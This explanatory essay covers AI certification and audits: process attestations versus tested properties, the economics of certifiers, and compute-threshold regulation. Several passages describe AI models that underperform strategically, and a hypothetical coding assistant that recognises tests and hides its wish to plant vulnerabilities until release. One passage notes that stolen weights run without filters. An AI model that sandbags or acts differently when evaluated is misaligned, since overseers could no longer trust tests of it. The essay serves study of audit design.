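# AI certification and audits that attest to process rather than capability

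## What a certificate for an AI system can attest to

In certification, an outside body examines a product, person or organisation against written criteria and attests to the result. Household appliances, coffee and factory management systems have carried certificates for decades, and some AI systems now do too. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, found seven programmes and proposals, including a Maltese government scheme for AI products that had not yet received any applications. Some certificates, and the audits behind them, cover what an AI system does, while others cover how its developer made and checked it. Readers who confuse the two can badly misjudge how safe the system is.

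Imagine a chatbot about which all of the following is true:

- Its developer used 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.
- Testers spent 3,000 hours on it before release.
- The company built it under a management system (documented policies, roles, controls and reviews) that an outside body had certified.
- In a stated test, it failed to help with a stated dangerous task: writing a working attack on a particular kind of hospital server.

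The statements about arithmetic, hours and management are *process attestations*. Whoever signs them vouches for what resources the developer used or which procedures it followed. The statement about the hospital server describes a *demonstrated property*, which testers showed by trying the system itself. If the same company, with the same computers, testers and paperwork, had produced a chatbot that wrote the attack fluently, the process attestations would still be true, but the statement about the server would be false.

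### From the claim to the relying party

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), in which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define terms for testing and certifying almost anything. An *attestation* is a signed statement by an identified party that a stated fact about a system or its developer is true. (ISO/IEC limits the term to statements that an object fulfils specified requirements.) An *audit* is an examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a report. The criteria must be set before the audit starts so the auditor knows what information to collect. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement, after an audit or test, that the object meets a standard. *Accreditation* is official confirmation that a body is competent to certify.

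ISO/IEC call an attestation by the developer a "declaration" and reserve "certification" for an attestation by a party that is independent of the developer and has no interest in using the product. A consultant whom the developer hires and controls counts as the developer.

The developer claims the 3,000 hours and supports the claim with timesheets, session logs and contractors' invoices. An assessor checks this evidence, and a certifier, which may be the same body, issues the certificate. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, treats that independent check as a precondition of any certificate. An accreditation body should vouch for the certifier. The *relying party* is whoever acts on the certificate, such as a hospital choosing a supplier, an insurer setting a premium, a court, or a regulator enforcing one of the new state laws on frontier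 AI. The hospital will probably never see the timesheets, only a name, a date and a logo, and it trusts that the developer, assessor, certifier and accreditation body did their jobs.

In September 2025, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found several certifications of competence in AI assurance on the market, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. UKAS has since been developing accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) records that a consortium began work in June 2026 on a code of ethics and a list of the skills that AI auditors need. A professional certificate for these auditors was still a future aim at that point.

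The ISO/IEC standard also distinguishes *verification*, which confirms a claim about past events or existing results, from *validation*, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A competent auditor with enough access could verify every statement in the list about the chatbot, including the test result, because they are all about the past. Verifying them would not tell the hospital how the chatbot will perform next year, which is what it wants to know.

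### Capability and safety

Capability is what a system can do, while safety depends on the harm it does, or lets others do, in use. The two don't always go together. A weak chatbot that invents drug doses is unsafe because it cannot get them right, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low. The paper also defines the frontier of AI by capability rather than computing power or research spending, because capability bears more directly on risk. The figure of 6 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore only indirect evidence about safety, since it is a clue to capability, which is one ingredient of risk.

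Even tests aimed at safety can measure different things. The hospital-server test checks whether a model lacks the ability to write an attack, so failure is the reassuring result. How reassuring it is depends on how hard the testers tried, since a model that could write the attack with better prompts or tools will also fail when testers make little effort. Brundage and colleagues add that more capable systems may be more likely to underperform strategically, in which case failure would not be evidence about their ability.

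Other tests check for reliable behaviour. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certificate of reliability for use in regulation. Before deployment, a certifier states that the probability of failure within a defined range of inputs does not exceed a set figure, δ. If a system's true failure rate were δ, its chance of passing all *n* cases drawn at random from that range would be (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a δ of one in a thousand, that chance drops below 5 per cent at about 3,000 cases. If the system passes them all, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. A record of 3,000 *hours* of testing that omits the results cannot support any such figure. The proposed certificate does not cover fairness, explainability or inputs outside the defined range.

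Testers may also attack a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a model that would otherwise fulfil them. A finding that the filter holds applies only to the configuration tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, a seemingly small change, such as a looser filter threshold or a newly connected tool, can materially alter the scope for misuse, and a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) can run the model without the filter.

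A certificate of demonstrated properties therefore becomes outdated. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's centre for data ethics, notes that in cybersecurity, a more detailed certificate may have a shorter useful life. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Process attestations stay accurate longer because they describe how a model was made rather than how it behaves. For example, the number of operations that went into a model is a historical fact, so later changes to the product cannot make the figure false.

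### Potemkin attributes

A hospital might want a process attestation even if a test comes closer to what it cares about, partly because outsiders have no other way of learning about process. Cihon and colleagues borrow two terms from management research. *Credence attributes* are those that outsiders can identify only by repeated observation or at great cost. For example, a single customer would struggle to tell whether a system treats groups of people fairly, but an organisation that collected enough cases could. *Potemkin attributes*, named after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend, are those that outsiders cannot identify at all without inside information. Their examples include how rigorously a developer tested its system.

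Cihon and colleagues list security among the Potemkin attributes in one place, but elsewhere count security against rare threats as a credence attribute. Both classifications seem fair, since an outside attack can reveal some weaknesses, while others can be found only by inspecting the company's own machines.

For the imagined chatbot, the arithmetic, the hours and the management system are all Potemkin attributes. The hospital-server result is closer to a credence attribute, because another team with access to the chatbot could run the test again. Process attestations are useful because customers have to take somebody's word for the number of testing hours, but they are weak because no customer will find proof that the number was false by using the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues observe that published material rarely shows the exact conditions under which a company ran an evaluation, or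 whether it softened or withheld bad results. The UK government reports that even assurance firms name lack of access to information about AI systems as a barrier to their work.

The American government tried process attestation on a large scale with ordinary software. Its agencies use commercial products and have to rely on the producers for security, as Vought acknowledges in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). A September 2022 policy therefore required agencies to obtain signed attestations of secure development from their suppliers, and the White House approved a common form in March 2024, as MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* recounts. In ISO/IEC terms these were declarations, because the producers attested to their own practices. Vought, the director of the White House budget office, cancelled the requirement on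 23 January 2026. He objected that the scheme put compliance ahead of real investment in security and did not account for insecure hardware, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026).

In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, writing as head of the industry group SAFECode, says that the attestation was not especially onerous and that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying requirements. If so, an agency could take a truthful form as a sign that a supplier was doing roughly what a serious supplier does. That is more useful to know about an unfamiliar supplier than about one with an established reputation, but in either case the agency could not learn from the form whether the product had a vulnerability.

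### Governance, model and application audits

An AI audit can examine the company, the model or the finished product. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a type of audit for each. A *governance audit* examines the developer's organisational procedures, lines of accountability and quality management. A *model audit* examines the model's capabilities and limits after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An *application audit* checks that the intended function of a product built on the model is lawful and ethically sound, and monitors the product's effects over time. In the paper's terms, governance audits are process-oriented, while model and application audits are performance-oriented.

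A governance audit covers the chatbot's certified management system. In practice, it also covers the arithmetic and the hours, which fit into the records of development and testing that the scheme asks governance auditors to create. The hospital-server test belongs to a model audit if the testers had the bare model, and to an application audit if they had the finished chatbot with its filters on. Performance results are also limited in scope. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Mökander and colleagues recommend for model audits, scores a model's truthfulness on 817 questions across 38 fields, but they warn that a high score does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field.

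They consider six areas of risk, and governance audits directly address only some of them. A review of licences and access rules can reduce malicious use, and a review of how the developer gathered and cleaned its data can reduce leaks of private information. For most of the other areas, including discrimination and misinformation, they expect only an indirect effect, through greater openness about what a model is for and where it fails.

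The best argument against relying on tests alone comes from Brundage and colleagues, who describe *abstraction errors*. An auditor commits one by treating a correct finding about the thing examined as a finding about the whole. For example, a developer may have a well-controlled flagship product but also an internal research model or a customer's special version with looser guardrails. Or the auditor may test one set of filters while the public uses another. Further testing of the flagship will not expose either problem, but records of what the company trained, what it released and who approved the changes might. On this view, process evidence is useful mainly as a check on test evidence. It falls well short of proving safety, but it helps a relying party judge whether the system that passed is the system on sale, and how far to trust the people who recorded the results.

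A certificate can fail in two ways, which Cihon and colleagues call *symbol-substance decoupling* and *means-ends decoupling*. In the first, the certificate is inaccurate, as when the testers did not put in their 3,000 hours. In the second, the certificate is accurate but its criteria fail to serve their purpose, as when the testers put in every hour and the chatbot is still dangerous. Developers seldom look for the second failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations in which few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

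Anyone who relies on an attestation about an AI system needs to know what it establishes, given who signed it and what evidence they saw, and what that fact implies about safety. The second depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often safe systems carry the certificate than unsafe ones.

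## When a process certificate says something about safety

Before the hospital sees a certificate, it has some idea of how likely the chatbot is to be safe. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the certificate should change that idea:

*posterior odds of safety = prior odds of safety × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are what the hospital believed beforehand, and the posterior odds are what it should believe afterwards.

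Suppose a market contains 1,000 chatbots, of which 700 are safe, so the prior odds that a chatbot is safe are 7 to 3, or about 2.33. (All the figures here are invented.) Every developer applies for a certificate, and the auditors pass 95 per cent of the safe chatbots and 80 per cent of the unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19, so a certificate raises the odds to about 2.77. In total, 665 safe chatbots and 240 unsafe ones are certified, which means about 73.5 per cent of certified chatbots are safe, compared with 70 per cent of all the chatbots.

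If tougher auditors still pass 95 per cent of the safe chatbots but only 20 per cent of the unsafe ones, the ratio is 4.75 and a certified chatbot is safe about 91.7 per cent of the time. Passing every safe chatbot in the first case would have raised the hospital's chance of getting a safe one only to 74.5 per cent, so the certificate's value depends mostly on how many unsafe systems the auditors reject.

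In practice, developers choose whether to apply. *Adverse selection* occurs when those with the most to hide are the most eager to be certified. A developer with a strong reputation may see little point in a certificate, while one whom customers distrust may need it badly. Researchers have measured this pattern among trust seals for websites. Suppose that 80 per cent of unsafe developers apply but only 40 per cent of safe ones, and that auditors pass 80 per cent of the unsafe applicants and 95 per cent of the safe ones, as they did at first. A certified chatbot is now safe about 58 per cent of the time and an uncertified one about 80 per cent. The hospital should prefer a chatbot without the certificate, even though each audit is as accurate as before.

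| | Certified chatbots | Share of certified that are safe | Share of uncertified that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apply, 80% of unsafe pass | 905 | 73.5% | 37% |
| All apply, 20% of unsafe pass | 725 | 91.7% | 13% |
| Unsafe developers twice as likely to apply, 80% of unsafe applicants pass | 458 | 58% | 80% |

With an audit this lenient, a certificate becomes evidence against safety once unsafe developers are about 1.2 times as likely to apply as safe ones. With the tougher audit, a certified chatbot would still have about an 85 per cent chance of being safe even if unsafe developers were twice as likely to apply.

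Two hospitals that disagree about AI companies in general should still agree on which of two certificates is better news. Milgrom (1981) proves in *Good News and Bad News* that one signal is better news than another for every possible prior exactly when its likelihood ratio is higher. He calls a signal with a ratio of 1 neutral.

Several certificates can also provide more evidence than one, but only if each supplies independent evidence. Five independent certificates, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise the hospital's confidence from 70 to about 85 per cent. If the same large companies with the same compliance departments collect all five, the last four add very little.

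### Three links between process and safety

The likelihood ratio of a real AI certificate is hard to measure, because someone would have to find out how many unsafe systems carry it. A relying party can still ask why the ratio should be above 1. For a process certificate, it could be above 1 for three reasons: the procedure makes systems safer, unsafe developers find the procedure more expensive to complete, or the procedure would probably have exposed a fault if there had been one.

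A procedure may make systems safer directly, for example by requiring engineers to fix known flaws before each release. It won't do so if it has no effect on the harm in question, or if the developer completes the paperwork without doing the work. If a law forced every developer to fix its flaws, the whole market might become safer, but the certificate would no longer distinguish one developer from another. An assessor would instead account for the benefit by lowering the initial estimate of risk for every developer.

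The prospect of a certificate may also lead developers to take more care. In the model in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), a certifier gives sellers more reason to produce good products, although quality stays below the level that fully informed buyers would obtain. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The certifier in this model sees an agent's true risk plus random error, and wants high confidence that this reading will fall within a limit. If the limit is 10, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the certifier wants 95 per cent confidence, the true risk must be about 6.7 or lower. Spending on safety always raises the chance of passing, but with errors of this shape it helps agents near the limit most and those far above or below it only a little.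 Some unsafe agents will pass by luck, so the paper recommends monitoring, liability and rules for suspension after certification.

Even a procedure that does nothing for safety can be informative if unsafe developers find it too expensive. Suppose a certificate brings any developer £10 million in extra sales. A careful developer already keeps the records that auditors want, so certification costs it £4 million. A careless one would have to reconstruct its records for £12 million, so only the careful developer applies. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) gives the general condition that the signal must bring a net gain to one type and a net loss to the other. Spence's model of education rests on the same idea. A high price alone is not enough, because both developers would apply if certification cost each of them £9 million, and neither would if it cost each of them £11 million.

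AI tools can break this link by making imitation cheaper. If a chatbot can draft convincing policies and test reports, the careless developer's bill might fall from £12 million to £6 million, and it would then apply for the certificate too. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models a sender who signals through the quality of a piece of work. A weak sender refrains from imitating a strong one only if imitation would cost at least as much as it would gain. When AI help has a joining fee and a low price per use, the weak sender uses it over some range of quality, while the strong sender, who would save less, still works by hand. This shrinks the strong sender's cost advantage in that range, and under some conditions both types send the same signal.

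A thorough search that finds no serious fault is evidence of safety. Suppose a hospital thinks a chatbot is 70 per cent likely to be safe, and that 3,000 hours of testing would expose a serious fault in 75 per cent of unsafe chatbots and never raise a false alarm. If developers always withdraw a chatbot when testers find such a fault, the likelihood ratio for a released chatbot with 3,000 certified hours is 4, and the hospital can raise its estimate to about 90 per cent. If only half of developers would withdraw it, the estimate rises to 79 per cent. If they would all release it anyway and still get the certificate, the estimate stays at 70 per cent. The hospital therefore needs to know what the developer would have done with a bad result, and it can't learn that from a count of hours.

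The link also breaks if a system behaves differently when tested. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned (it aims to write secure code) or misaligned (it prefers to plant vulnerabilities). If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random in 1 per cent of tasks, its probability of passing 1,000 tests would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so a clean record would cut the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that could recognise tests and behave well until its release would pass as often as an aligned one, and the odds would stay even. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. Kovařík and colleagues also cite cases in which language models already on the market recognised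 that they were being evaluated.

*Bounding the Black Box* tries to remove the need for any of these links by proposing a certificate of reliability that would replace open-ended process requirements with a test of results. The paper works through the example of an automatic emergency brake, but leaves the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

### When silence counts against a developer

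Some developers will publish nothing about their testing, and customers have to decide what to infer from that. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many are in each box and cannot lie about it, because buyers can count them afterwards. If he says nothing, buyers conclude the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude he has exactly six. Buyers always assume the worst that is consistent with his words, so he does best to state the number.

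Milgrom reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts but not falsify them. His proof assumes that buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding something and can absorb everything he reports. If they can absorb only *k* facts, the salesman gives them the *k* most favourable. By this reasoning, a developer that ran forty evaluations and has space for five in its summary will publish the best five, and a careful reader should assume that the other results were no better than the worst of the five.

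All of this depends on claims that somebody can check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" is too vague. When good sellers cannot prove their quality, good and bad products sell at the same price. This is the "lemons" problem, named after bad used cars, and *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates it in a market for AI systems. Grossman suggests warranties as a solution, since a seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can still promise to pay if it breaks down. An AI developer could likewise promise compensation for a defined failure, though the promise would be worth little if the damage exceeded what the company could pay.

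The claim "Our chatbot is safe" is hard to check. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that a certificate should contain only claims about what can feasibly be known, and warns that it may be hard to give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever break a safety constraint. "We tested it for 3,000 hours" is much easier to check if an auditor can see the records, so customers can press developers to disclose their process. But if a developer doesn't disclose its hours, customers can infer at most that it did little testing. To infer poor safety from that, they also need the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely little testing is for an unsafe chatbot than for a safe one.

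Developers can also have innocent reasons for silence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that publishing details of a classifier or an internal monitoring system could expose its weaknesses to attackers, so a silent developer might be protecting a good safeguard or hiding a bad one. The paper also notes that pressure to publish may discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, in case they have to disclose what they find. Unlike Grossman's seller, who always knows what is in the box, a developer can choose not to look and then truthfully report that it knows of no fault.

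### Why a certifier may sell very little information

A certifier can also profit from buyers' suspicion of sellers who disclose nothing. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

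Celik and Strausz (2026) give a stark example in *Informative Certification*, converted here into pounds. Sellers differ in the chance, θ, that their product is good, with θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. If buyers believe a seller's chance is θ, that seller can earn θ² million pounds. With no certifier, buyers take every seller to be average, with θ = 0.5, so each earns £250,000. A certifier then offers a certificate for £250,000 without testing anything. Buyers assume that any seller without it has θ = 0 and will pay nothing extra for the product. Every seller except the very worst therefore buys the certificate, earns £250,000 from buyers and hands it all to the certifier. Buyers know no more than before, and each seller is £250,000 worse off.

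This outcome depends on the monopoly and on the fee. Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, show that a certifier who charges everyone the same flat fee maximises its profit with a coarse certificate that groups some low-quality sellers with high-quality ones, because a low-quality seller will not pay the full fee to have its low quality announced. Real certifiers often issue coarse certificates. According to *Coarse Grades*, pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, typically keep exact test results confidential.

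Celik and Strausz distinguish between revealing what sellers already know about their products and running tests that produce new evidence. Their monopoly certifier fully reveals what sellers know, for instance by selling the same empty certificate at many prices and letting buyers infer quality from the price each seller chose. But it restricts testing, even when testing costs it nothing. Better tests would make the cheap certificates meant for poor sellers attractive to good sellers, who are more likely to do well in them, and the certifier would have to give good sellers a discount to keep them from switching. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should concentrate on encouraging new evidence. That seems right for AI, where a developer may not know what its own model can do until somebody tests it.

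### Formal models of AI certification and audit

Regulators could also try to set the fee and the reward so that unsafe developers choose not to apply. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who can see only how a system behaves, charges a fee to enter the market and grants licences whose value depends on test results. Suppose the regulator uses the lenient audit from earlier, which 95 per cent of safe systems and 80 per cent of unsafe ones pass. The fee is £900,000, and a licence is worth £1 million to a provider that passes and nothing to one that fails. A safe provider expects to earn £950,000 before the fee, so it enters. An unsafe one expects £800,000, so the fee keeps it out, even though the audit result alone barely changed the hospital's mind.

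The result holds only if providers know their own chances of passing and care about expected profit, and if the regulator can limit what a licence is worth. Singh and colleagues allow for this limit by capping the price a provider may charge. Without the cap, an unsafe provider that stood to make £2 million from passing would expect £1.6 million, so it would pay the fee.

Their main theorem is that such a scheme can enforce a rule perfectly if and only if the set of non-compliant test results is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex, which means that any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. Checklists usually fail this condition. Suppose that a chatbot must refuse at least 80 per cent of requests for help with weapons and 80 per cent of requests for help with hacking. One model refuses 70 per cent of the weapons requests and 95 per cent of the hacking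 requests, and another does the reverse, so neither complies. But a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 82.5 per cent of both kinds and pass, without improving either model. The regulator could ban such mixtures, but would then shut out some providers that do comply. This is a problem for AI governance because many standards are checklists. The result applies only to evidence from outside the company, however, and an auditor with inside access could see that the provider was switching between two non-compliant models.

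Developers can also respond to an audit by working on whatever it measures. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) considers an audit service that publishes figures such as failure rates for named categories of test, with random noise added to protect the people in the data. The auditor first decides how precise each figure will be and which ones to follow up, and the developer then chooses where to spend its effort. The paper proves that this creates strategic blind spots, and argues that auditors should design the noise with the developer's response in mind. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users who decide whether to trust AI systems, developers who decide whether to follow safety rules or race to market, and regulators who respond to incentives of their own. Everyone learns by copying those who do well. The paper finds that the regulators' incentives make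 an important difference.

Even an incorruptible certifier would have to accept some mistakes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any method that never certifies an unsafe agent will fail to certify at least one safe agent. The proof constructs that agent from the method itself. The lack of a certificate therefore does not prove that an agent is unsafe. The theorem does not establish how common such missed agents are, and it does not apply to a certifier willing to pass an occasional unsafe system.

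## Attesting to the compute used in training

The imagined chatbot's certificate records that its developer used 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. This figure is an estimate. Developers estimate training compute from either the model's design or the machines that trained it, and each method leaves something out.

### Two ways to calculate the figure

A language model reads its training data as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. This gives the first formula:

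*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

If the chatbot has 500 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

*training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time*

Chips run below their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data, and utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve. For example, a developer that ran 20,000 chips for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have used about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

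Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give both formulas and apply them to eight real models. The examples show that compute is a poor guide to a model's size. One model with 600 million parameters took more compute than another with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens rather than 3.3 trillion.

The token formula covers only the work of passing training data through the model, so it can miss the work of producing that data, which is sometimes far greater. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations searching for each move and only about 10¹¹ learning from it, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. An estimate that covered only the learning would have missed more than 99 per cent of the total. The formula also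 gives too high a figure if someone enters the full number of parameters for a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of them for each token. Long documents add operations that the formula leaves out, but usually not many. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

The hardware formula counts everything the chips did, whatever the training method. But it cannot separate two jobs that shared a chip, and it misses work done on machines outside the developer's control, for example when the developer pays to use another company's model. The result also depends heavily on the utilisation figure. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20 and 60 per cent, which for the chatbot's 20,000 chips gives a total between 3.1 × 10²⁵ and 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Peak speed varies too, since a chip can run about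 twice as fast with less precise numbers.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both results and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which for the chatbot is 6.1 × 10²⁵. The European Commission lets developers choose their method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. This standard is demanding if two reasonable methods differ by 40 per cent on average, although an error of this size matters only when a model is close to a legal limit.

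### The legal thresholds and what counts towards them

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". California, New York and Illinois count a model as a "frontier model" above 10²⁶ operations, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The chatbot would therefore be above the EU threshold but below the states'. Its developer would have had to run the same chips for about 145 days, rather than 90, to reach 10²⁶.

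The Illinois total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, while reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers.) The European Commission's guidelines go into more detail:

| Counts towards the EU total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) |
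| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a parent model from which this one is distilled |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them |

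Some of these choices are debatable. Erben and colleagues would leave out most synthetic data because other developers could reuse it and no one can easily tell how much computation went into a given sample. The exclusion for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, seems more serious. A developer could spend 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a parent model, keep it in-house, and sell a smaller model that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to distil. The smaller model would fall below the European threshold even though much of its ability came from a model trained with twenty times the threshold amount.

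The EU figure excludes compute used for evaluations and red-teaming. This makes sense because neither makes a model more capable, but it also means that customers cannot use the figure to judge how thoroughly anyone tested the model.

### A reason for scrutiny

Under these laws, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold takes on duties such as assessing catastrophic risks and reporting serious incidents. None of the laws treats the compute figure as a pass mark, and the figure has no bearing on whether the developer performs those duties well.

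Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*, where they propose that regulators use compute only as an initial filter. They argue that more compute tends to reduce a model's *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts data. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, because people can misuse them for more ambitious purposes and will rely on them more. These correlations are imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use it to select models for closer examination, then use capability tests to determine which safeguards the developer needs. American environmental regulators similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

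Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests are a better guide to risk than training compute, but a developer can run those tests only once it has a model. It can estimate compute before training begins, in time to improve its security against theft. Unless it finds a better training method, it also cannot reduce the compute without making the model weaker. A cloud company can check how much compute was used without seeing the model or its data. A compute threshold also spares small firms, because renting enough chips to reach it is expensive. At the prices they assume, renting chips for 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million.

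Training a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations makes dangerous abilities more likely, so a hospital would be wrong to read the figure as a mark of quality. That much compute might also make some accidents less likely, since more capable models can be more accurate and harder to trick. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. The likelihood ratio for "this model took a lot of compute" could therefore be above or below 1, depending on the harm the hospital has in mind.

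Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, rejected compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She expected fixed thresholds to fail and called the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). In Erben and colleagues' summary, she argues that small models often outperform larger ones, that good data and better training techniques can matter as much as raw compute, and that neither the 10²⁵ nor the 10²⁶ threshold has a clear scientific basis.

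Heim and Koessler concede much of this, but reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, since a filter can be useful without measuring risk accurately. The disagreement is therefore about how many dangerous models would fall below the threshold, and whether regulators have another way to catch them.

### How the two positions have aged

Hooker was right about efficiency. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, developers once needed a model with about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent. Erben and colleagues describe a later model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that added about 2 per cent to its compute. Small models still seem worse than large ones at reasoning across many subjects, but a developer can add a particular skill, possibly a dangerous one, without noticeably changing the compute figure.

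Heim and Koessler had also advised regulators to count only *pre-training*, the initial large run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on later training that improved its reasoning. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, admit that they would probably not have foreseen this a year earlier. Legislators in Illinois and the EU were wise to count later training too, but counting it does not solve the problem. If the chatbot's developer used a fifth more compute to teach it to reason, the total would rise from 6 × 10²⁵ to 7.2 × 10²⁵, which would be a poor guide to how much the model had improved.

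Training compute can also fall from one model to the next. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train well-known models, judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. If so, a regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

Users can also make a model more capable by giving it more compute when it answers, for example by letting it think for longer or write a hundred answers and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. The gains have limits, since a model from the GPT-4 generation might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute. Regulators could not simply add this compute to the training total, because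 it depends on how each customer uses the model. Erben and colleagues place it outside the scope of thresholds for developers. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it does not help a hospital that wants to know what the chatbot can do on the hospital's own computers.

A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026, according to Mondaq. Training is also becoming more efficient, so a model of a given ability needs less compute each year, which may be a reason to lower the threshold instead. A regulator therefore has to choose whether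 to track the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger.

On balance, this evidence supports using compute as a filter, but it gives little confidence in the models that the filter lets through. The EU is better placed than the three American states because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough. The states define a frontier model by compute alone, so Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to them.

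### How an outsider could check the figure

Regulators have to worry that developers will understate their compute or hide a training run altogether, because reporting a high figure brings regulatory duties. If customers treated compute as a sign of quality, developers would have a reason to exaggerate it instead.

The simplest check is to compare the two estimates. To escape the EU's rules, the chatbot's developer would have to understate its compute sixfold. If it altered only one estimate, the gap would be suspicious, since honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than ten times as implausible, but that threshold would miss this developer. An understatement would be harder to detect for a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, because the developer would need to understate its compute by only a third, which would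 look like ordinary disagreement between methods. A developer could also falsify both estimates so that they agreed, since it supplies the information for each.

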